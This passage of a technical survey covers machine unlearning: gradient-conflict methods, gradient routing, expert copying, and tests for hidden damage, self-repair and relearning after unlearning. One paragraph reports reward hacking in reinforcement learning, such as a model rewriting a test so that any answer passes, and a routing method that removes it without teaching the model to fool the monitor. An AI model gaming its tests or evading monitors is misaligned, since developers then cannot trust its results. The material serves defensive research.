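The encryption neuron shows how a conflict arises and how to remove it. One step of training on the forget loss alone, with a learning rate of 0.2, takes the weights from (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.2). There the gradients are $g_f = (0.6, 0.6)$ and $g_r = (-0.2, 0)$, and their product is −0.12. Another such step would lower $w_e$ further and do more harm to backup requests. The engineer can remove the conflicting part by projection:

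$$g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r = (0.6, 0.6) + 3 \times (-0.2, 0) = (0, 0.6).$$

The next step now lowers only $w_m$, the weight on malicious purpose, and backup requests suffer no further harm.

Many methods from multi-task learning apply such corrections to both gradients and look for steps that harm neither goal. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, argue that treating the two goals equally suits unlearning badly. Training has already optimised the retain loss about as far as it will go, but the forget loss has not been optimised at all, so a method that requires progress on both can stall. The neuron is an extreme case. At the starting weights (1, 0), $g_r$ is zero, so setting $\mu_r = 1$ satisfies the definition of Pareto stationarity before any unlearning has happened, even though (1, −1) is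 better on forgetting and just as good on retention.

Zhou and colleagues therefore correct only the forget gradient, and let the retain loss rise a little at each step. The update direction is

$$d = g_f + \lambda\,g_r, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{-g_f \cdot g_r - \varepsilon}{\|g_r\|^2}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated rise per unit of step size. In the example, $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the projection above. With $\varepsilon = 0.04$, $\lambda$ drops from 3 to 2 and the direction becomes (0.2, 0.6), which forgets faster and gives up some of the activation on backup requests. If the two gradients are exactly opposed, a tolerance of zero stops training altogether, and a positive one buys forgetting at a controlled price. The total rise in the retain loss is roughly limited by the sum of the tolerances times the step sizes, so $\varepsilon$ works like a damage budget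 paid in instalments. It limits the training loss, though, and the engineer still has to test the capabilities themselves.

Computing both gradients at each step doubles the main part of the computation. The *implicit* version avoids this by checking how much the retain loss changed after the last step. It raises $\lambda$ if the loss rose by more than the tolerance and lowers $\lambda$ otherwise. The table shows results for an image classifier that had to forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

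| Method | Forgotten images misclassified | Accuracy on remaining training images | Test accuracy | Relative running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 100% | 100% | 94.7% | – |
| Fixed weighted sum | 98.4% | 96.9% | 91.0% | 15.7 |
| Projection of both gradients | 98.7% | 98.6% | 92.7% | 27.7 |
| Projection of the forget gradient only | 99.5% | 99.3% | 93.7% | 27.7 |
| Implicit version | 99.6% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 18.4 |

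The ranking is consistent with the objection, but the even-handed method fell short on forgetting by less than a point and beat the fixed sum on every measure of accuracy. Stalling was therefore a minor problem in this test.

A later method treats both goals alike and changes the forget loss instead. Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning*, argue that much of the conflict comes from maximizing the model's loss on the forgotten images, which has no upper limit. They instead train the model's predictions on those images to match a reference, either a uniform distribution over the classes or the model's average prediction on images it has never seen. With ten classes, the uniform version of the new loss can't exceed $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. They then project each goal's gradient so that it conflicts with neither goal, and average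 the two.

In their test, a network had to forget random images from CIFAR-10. This is untraining rather than removing a skill, so the goal is again to match a network retrained without those images. Each cell gives the percentage of forgotten images that the network misclassifies, then its accuracy on the images it should keep.

| Method | Forgetting 10% of images | Forgetting 50% of images |
|---|---|---|
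| Retraining from scratch | 5.7 / 100 | 19.5 / 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 11.3 / 88.7 | 55.8 / 44.3 |
| Unseen-image reference, fixed weights | 7.3 / 99.2 | 3.9 / 98.2 |
| Unseen-image reference, projection | 6.5 / 99.4 | 2.0 / 98.9 |
| Uniform reference, fixed weights | 1.0 / 99.2 | 1.6 / 99.1 |
| Uniform reference, projection | 1.4 / 99.1 | 11.2 / 90.6 |

Khosrowshahli and colleagues measure the gaps to the retrained network in test accuracy and on a membership inference attack, then average the two. When the network had to forget a tenth of the images, their best version had an average gap of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the best existing method. Most of that improvement came from the bounded loss, since the same version with fixed weights had a gap of 2.7.

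When the model had to forget half the images, it barely forgot anything with the unseen-image reference, and projection made it forget even less, as Zhou and colleagues' objection predicts. But with the uniform reference, projection made it forget more, so the outcome also depends on the loss.

Both studies used image models, and conflicts in language models may look different. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026) measured the angles between the gradients of three goals in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The goals were to forget the target while keeping general ability, to keep answering questions on neighbouring topics, and to resist attacks that start the model's answer for it. The cosines between the gradients were only 0.04 to 0.08, so the goals neither helped nor directly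 opposed one another. Zhong and colleagues attribute this partly to format, because forget sets often consist of long passages and retain sets of short questions. Rewriting everything as questions and answers made the gradients much more alike. However, the first goal already combines forgetting and retention, so these cosines don't measure the conflict between the two.

### Training the functions into separate components

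An engineer who controls the original training can try to prevent mixed components from forming. In *gradient routing*, the model uses all its components to process an example, but the engineer blocks some of the resulting updates so that chosen data changes only a chosen region of the network. Deleting that region after training should remove what the model learned from that data.

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tried this on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", and routed the updates from those tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those neurons and fine-tuned the model on ordinary text for 32 steps. They then tried to restore the lost knowledge with two hazardous examples. The table gives prediction loss.

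| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After both rounds of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Deletion alone hurt ordinary text more than hazardous text, so the routed neurons still served both. The brief fine-tuning repaired nearly all the damage to ordinary text. Loss on hazardous biology remained 0.18 higher, equivalent to about 20 per cent more perplexity, which is a selective but modest effect. The table leaves out any harm that routing did during training. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, performance on the stories to keep declined in proportion to the amount of data that Cloud and colleagues routed.

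Routing tolerates missing labels better than filtering out the hazardous data does. Once a region has learned useful features from labelled examples, the network also uses those features on unlabelled examples of the same kind. That reduces its prediction errors on them, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. When they labelled only some of the stories to forget, routing removed more than filtering did.

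Selective gradient masking, a 2025 successor, blocks updates to weights, whereas the original method blocked gradients flowing through activations. It also switches off the designated region whenever the model trains on data known to be harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. At any given loss on other topics, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. The method needed more computing, by 5 per cent according to one part of the paper and 6 per cent according to another.

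Shilov and colleagues also measured how much leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a small bilingual model to confine Spanish to the designated region but left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted that region, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Whether the trend continues to models a thousand times larger is unknown. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies similar masking to text that a model memorises word for word, with separate weights for the memorised text and for everything else.

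The same idea can help when the unwanted behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward in a way the developer didn't intend, for instance by rewriting a test so that any answer passes. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, add two sets of new neurons to the model. When a monitor flags an attempt as a hack, only one set learns from it, and the researchers delete that set after training. The monitor never affects the reward, so training doesn't reward the model for fooling it.

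They tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles and a monitor that caught only one of three kinds of hack. When they penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped using that hack but switched to another on about 26 per cent of attempts. With routing, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero after the deletion, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training, which matched the best alternatives. When they trained the model without routing, deleting the same set afterwards left hacking at about 22 per cent, so most of the reduction came from routing. The method needs a second training environment where hacking isn't possible, which developers may not always have.

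These methods come too late for a model that has already learned to write ransomware. REX, the method that Jin and colleagues were testing when they compared RMU with its rivals, moves existing knowledge instead. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many separate blocks of neurons ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The procedure has four steps:

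1. In each layer, copy the eight experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training so that hazardous text updates only the copies, while general text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off.
3. Delete the copies.
4. Apply a light round of RMU to remove what is left.

On Qwen3.5, this cut accuracy on hazardous biology from 83.2 to 32.4 per cent, where RMU alone reached 44.1. But it also lowered the MMLU score by 5.2 points from the original model, while RMU caused no loss. Biology and health subjects accounted for more than half of that drop. The paper reports a change of less than 3 points because it compares the model with and without the copied experts. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 did more damage, lowering accuracy on school mathematics from 71.4 to 53.6 per cent.

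In return, the removal lasted better with REX. After the same ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3.5's accuracy on hazardous biology was 42.8 per cent with REX and 78.3 per cent with RMU. The developer can also keep the deleted experts and put them back for approved users, such as biosecurity researchers. Putting them back restored accuracy to 80.8 per cent.

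## Testing for missed damage and for recovery

RMU cut Qwen3.5's accuracy on hazardous biology without reducing its accuracy on MMLU, but ordinary fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy. An engineer could not have predicted this from the first two results. The table lists the checks that would catch this and other hidden failures, with the most laborious last.

| Check | Sign of failure |
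|---|---|
| Choose the operating point on one set of examples and test it on another | The result is clearly worse on the new examples |
| Test neighbouring abilities as well as general benchmarks, with open-ended questions as well as multiple choice | General scores hold up while neighbouring abilities or written answers get worse |
| Make a random change of equal size | It reduces the unwanted function about as much as the real intervention |
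| Repeat with other seeds and data samples | Results vary by more than the damage budget |
| Change the wording and format of the prompts | The effect shrinks or disappears |
| Rescore the remaining components and ablate those that have become important | The unwanted function drops much further |
| Train the model briefly and compare it with one that never had the function | The function returns much faster than the other model learns it |

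### Damage close to the target

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They had a language model write questions around keywords from the forget set, and discarded any that could be answered from the forget set. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10. In Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered MMLU accuracy only from 58.5 to 57.4 per cent, but the average score on 105 neighbouring questions fell from 7.8 to 4.5, and 46 per cent of the answers got the lowest score. The model could no longer explain coherently how virology relates to molecular biology and medicine.

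The paper also reports a failure rate of 98.7 per cent. For that test, Ko and colleagues trained a model to search for questions that the unlearned model would fail, and kept those with the worst answers. The figure shows that such questions exist, but not how often a user would ask one.

MMLU differs from the neighbouring questions in both subject and format, so this comparison can't show which difference hid the damage. Other studies suggest that both matter. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) kept the format fixed and varied the distance from the forget set. After gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, multiple-choice accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on other text from the same domain and 2.9 on distant domains. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) compared formats on material that the models were meant to keep, and found the most damage on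 fill-in-the-blank questions and the least on multiple choice. Models seem to remain able to pick out a right answer after damage stops them from producing it. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that multiple-choice tests of twelve methods on Llama-3-8B often overstated success and missed damage to written answers.

An engineer can partly predict which neighbours are at risk. Su and colleagues define a leakage ratio for any evaluation set $e$ and forget set $f$:

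$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{PPL}_e^{after}/\text{PPL}_e^{before})}{\log(\text{PPL}_f^{after}/\text{PPL}_f^{before})},$$

where PPL is perplexity. A ratio of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means that the evaluation set suffers as much as the target. In the Llama test, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on the same domain and 2.4-fold elsewhere, which gives ratios of about 0.8 and 0.5. (Gradient ascent has no retain term, so these are high.) A predictor that used only features of the texts, such as their similarity and length, explained 82 per cent of the variation in $\rho$ on topics left out of its training. In a further test on one new topic, the best predictor explained 71 per cent.

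Measured forgetting can also be misleading. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, the models made far fewer errors on forget-set questions that the unlearning hadn't used than on questions it had, so much of the apparent forgetting applied only to particular wordings. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a flaw in a lenient scoring rule, which accepts an answer if the right letter appears anywhere in it. One unlearned model began listing several letters and scored 0.90 under this rule when it should have scored 0.67. An engineer can detect this problem by scoring the same answers against a wrong letter, because a score that stays high shows that the rule isn't measuring knowledge.

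### Random changes of equal size

An intervention may weaken the unwanted function only because it disturbs the model a lot. The obvious control is to remove the same number of random components, but this can be too weak a test because it may barely disturb the model. When Orgad and colleagues removed random weights, for example, it had almost no effect on anything.

A better control also matches the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for an image model. Suppose a block's output is (3, −1, 2), so ablating it changes the activations by (−3, 1, −2). Flipping some of the signs at random might give (−3, −1, 2), a change of the same size that is unrelated to what the block computed. Alternatively, the engineer can match the damage. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched 5,000 random sets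 of three attention heads for the 16 sets most similar to their chosen three in depth, harm to the task and overall effect on the output.

### Variation between seeds

A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in a run. Researchers often repeat an unlearning method with several seeds but start each time from the same trained network. Lanyon and colleagues tested whether this is enough. They trained 75 copies of a small image network, ResNet-18, with different training seeds, and ran each unlearning method ten times on every copy. If $I$ is the number of trained networks and $J$ the number of unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

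$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{train} + \frac{\sigma^2_{unlearn}}{J}\right).$$

Repeating the unlearning on one network reduces only the variance due to the unlearning seed. When the original version of selective synaptic dampening removed a whole class, the variance in accuracy on the other classes averaged 120 between training seeds and 40 between unlearning seeds. Ten unlearning runs on one network therefore give a standard error of $\sqrt{120 + 40/10} \approx 11$ points. One run on each of ten networks reduces it to $\sqrt{160/10} = 4$ points.

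The corrected version always gives the same result on the same network, so repeat runs add no information. But accuracy on the forgotten class varied between networks, with a standard deviation of about 21 points. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that a researcher would need about 1,750 trained networks to estimate the average accuracy to within one point, whereas one network was enough for retraining with random labels.

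A smaller test on Llama-3.2-1B, using five training seeds and the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset, also showed large differences. With gradient ascent, the results covered nearly the whole possible range.

The finding matters to an engineer with only one model to edit because a method or threshold that worked on another model may fail on theirs. They don't need the average over all possible models, but they can still draw new forget and retain examples, repeat the selection, and check whether the loss of capability stays within the allowed limit.

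### Steering under changed conditions

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *FaithSteer-BENCH* whether steering keeps working when the prompts change. They chose the strength of each method on separate calibration data and then kept it fixed. The table shows the average probability that a model gave to the desired answer in a two-option test of hallucination. CAA adds the difference between the mean activations of two groups of examples, and ITI takes its direction from a classifier trained to separate the two groups.

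| Model and method | No steering | Steering, normal prompts | Added role instructions | Options labelled 1 and 2 | Question encoded in Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Llama-2-7B, ITI | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-7B, ITI | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Encoding the prompts in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, reduced every result to about chance. Steering may have failed, or a model of this size may be unable to decode the question. Running the unsteered model on the same encoded prompts would help to distinguish these explanations. The role instructions are a fairer test, and they reduced CAA's original gain on Llama by more than half.

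Ding and colleagues also set pass marks for three tests. To pass the control test, steering must raise the probability of the desired answer on normal prompts by at least 0.15, to at least 0.70, and meet further limits on accuracy and variability. To pass the general ability test, it must lower scores on general benchmarks by no more than 2 points. To pass the robustness test, it must keep at least 80 per cent of the probability it reached on normal prompts, even under the worst change of conditions. They applied these tests to CAA and ITI for refusal on four models. All eight combinations failed the control test, and seven failed the robustness test. Three of those seven had passed the general ability test, so an engineer who checked only for side effects on normal prompts would have approved them.

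CAA on Gemma-7B was the only combination that passed the robustness test, and it probably shouldn't have. Its probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which is 83 per cent of the original but no better than guessing. A weak effect can pass because its probability is close to chance to begin with. A better measure would be the gain over the unsteered model under the changed conditions, divided by the same gain on normal prompts.

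### Self-repair

*Self-repair* happens when other components compensate for an ablated one within the same run of the model, without retraining. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair between whole layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in several models, although it was imperfect and noisy.

Gong and colleagues give an example in GPT-2 Small. Three attention heads help the model continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The raw score (logit) for "Mary" is 2.57 higher than for "John". Removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

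To find such backups, the researchers measured each head's importance before and after removing the main heads, then ranked heads by the increase. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score computed on the intact model. The figure was 40 per cent when they removed the matched random heads instead, so the backups respond to the loss of those three heads rather than to damage in general.

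Some apparent backups are something else. Suppose one component adds 3 to an answer's score and another always subtracts a third of that. Ablating the first loses 3 but also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2. The second component looks as if it supplied the missing point, but it only stopped opposing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call this a *counterweight*, and describe a component's contribution as

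$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal from the first component (1 when intact, 0 when removed, −1 when reversed) and a counterweight has a negative $\gamma$. Weakening the signal by half tells the two explanations apart. A counterweight then moves half as far, whereas a true backup would do little until the signal fell below some level.

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 components and directions fitted this line on a true-or-false task, and 52 of them were counterweights. The engineer also has to deal with a true backup, because it can keep the unwanted function going, whereas a counterweight can restore only what it was already subtracting.

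Self-repair also hides collateral damage, and it may hide more in small models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that retrieve names in six Pythia models and compared the models once those heads had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The model with 410 million parameters made up for the whole loss, while the output of the model with 12 billion still lost about 0.38 logits. One reason is that certain heads lower the score of the name the model is about to predict, and they can offset the damage by lowering it less. They had about 1.1 logits of this suppression to release in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one. An engineer who tests an edit on a small model could therefore underestimate the damage to a large one.

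Some functions have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a backup after removing the components that represent whether something is alive, and found no strong, compact replacement in any of four models. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

### Relearning

*Relearning* is the return of a function through later training, and it can happen even after an engineer has deleted components. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) pruned neurons for particular concepts from two small models and retrained them. The concepts came back in neurons that had already represented similar ones.

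It can also be fast. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a test in which RMU had cut accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent, and very little training on retain-set material brought it back to 62.4. The share of the lost accuracy that returned is

$$\frac{62.4 - 29.9}{64.4 - 29.9} = 0.94.$$

In Jin and colleagues' test on Qwen3.5, the same calculation gives 0.87 for RMU and 0.20 for REX.

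Some of the accuracy that returns after fine-tuning may come from new learning. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy also rose on questions about the others. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU and couldn't have known anything about those authors, so it must have picked up patterns in the questions. The engineer should therefore give the same training to a model that never saw the forget set and count only the difference between the two models as recovery. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes this control, and its comparison model scored low throughout. An engineer can rarely retrain a large model without the forget set, but could instead measure how fast the model learns similar material that it never knew.

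Recovery also depends on the kind of later training. Fan and colleagues found that methods that push a model's predictions away from the original, such as NPO, generally held up better against retraining on part of the forget set. Methods that disrupt internal representations, such as RMU, held up better against fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. That advantage is only relative, given how much ordinary fine-tuning restored in Qwen3.5. The engineer should test both kinds of training.

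### Why low damage and easy recovery can go together

An intervention can block the use of knowledge without removing it. In the earlier example of a neuron that writes encryption code, training on both losses moved the weights from (1, 0) to (1, −1). The neuron could still write encryption code, so the model handled backup requests as well as before. That skill is also most of what ransomware needs, so the model would write ransomware again if later training moved the −1 back toward 0.

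Measurements inside real models fit this account. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that activations before and after unlearning stayed very similar through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the end. A change confined to the last layers has few ways to harm other functions, and training can undo it without rebuilding the earlier layers. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of how training on harmless text can undo unlearning. According to the theory, text on a related topic can strengthen the surviving knowledge even if it contains none of the deleted examples. The theory covers knowledge from fine-tuning, not from a model's original training.

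*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes blocking from removal in a network trained on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning quickly stopped the network from using some of the rules, but at first it could relearn most of them much faster than an untrained network learned them. After much longer fine-tuning this advantage disappeared, which suggests that the underlying representations had gone too. However, relearning slowed throughout fine-tuning because there was more blocking to undo. Slow relearning is therefore evidence of removal only if it is no faster than learning in an untrained network.

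Ko and colleagues found that repairing the damage can also bring back harmful answers. They trained an unlearned model to match the original model's predictions on the harmless questions that had exposed the damage. Its average score on the neighbouring questions rose from 3.5 to 7.2, but the share of harmful answers on the forget set rose from zero to 90 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, which uses a different training objective, restored the score to 7.5 with 10 per cent harmful answers, so repairing the damage doesn't have to bring back as many harmful answers.

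Low damage doesn't prove that the knowledge is still there, because damage could also be low if the two functions use separate components. Only the relearning test can distinguish these cases. Its result matters most when outsiders will be able to train the model. A company that keeps the weights private may accept knowledge being blocked rather than removed, as long as it repeats the tests after every update.

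### Models covered by the tests

Most of this evidence comes from models with no more than 13 billion parameters.

| Check | Main models tested |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring and open-ended questions | Language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Training seeds | ResNet-18, a linear model for ranking search results, and Llama-3.2-1B |
| Steering under changed conditions | Six language models with 2 to 13 billion parameters |
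| Self-repair | Language models from GPT-2 Small to Pythia-12B |
| Relearning | DistilBERT, DistilGPT2, Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5 |

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the search for damage to neighbouring knowledge to models that take images and text, where combining the two can cause failures that neither causes alone. An engineer would have to extrapolate to the largest commercial models, and the Pythia results show that self-repair can change substantially with size even below 13 billion parameters.
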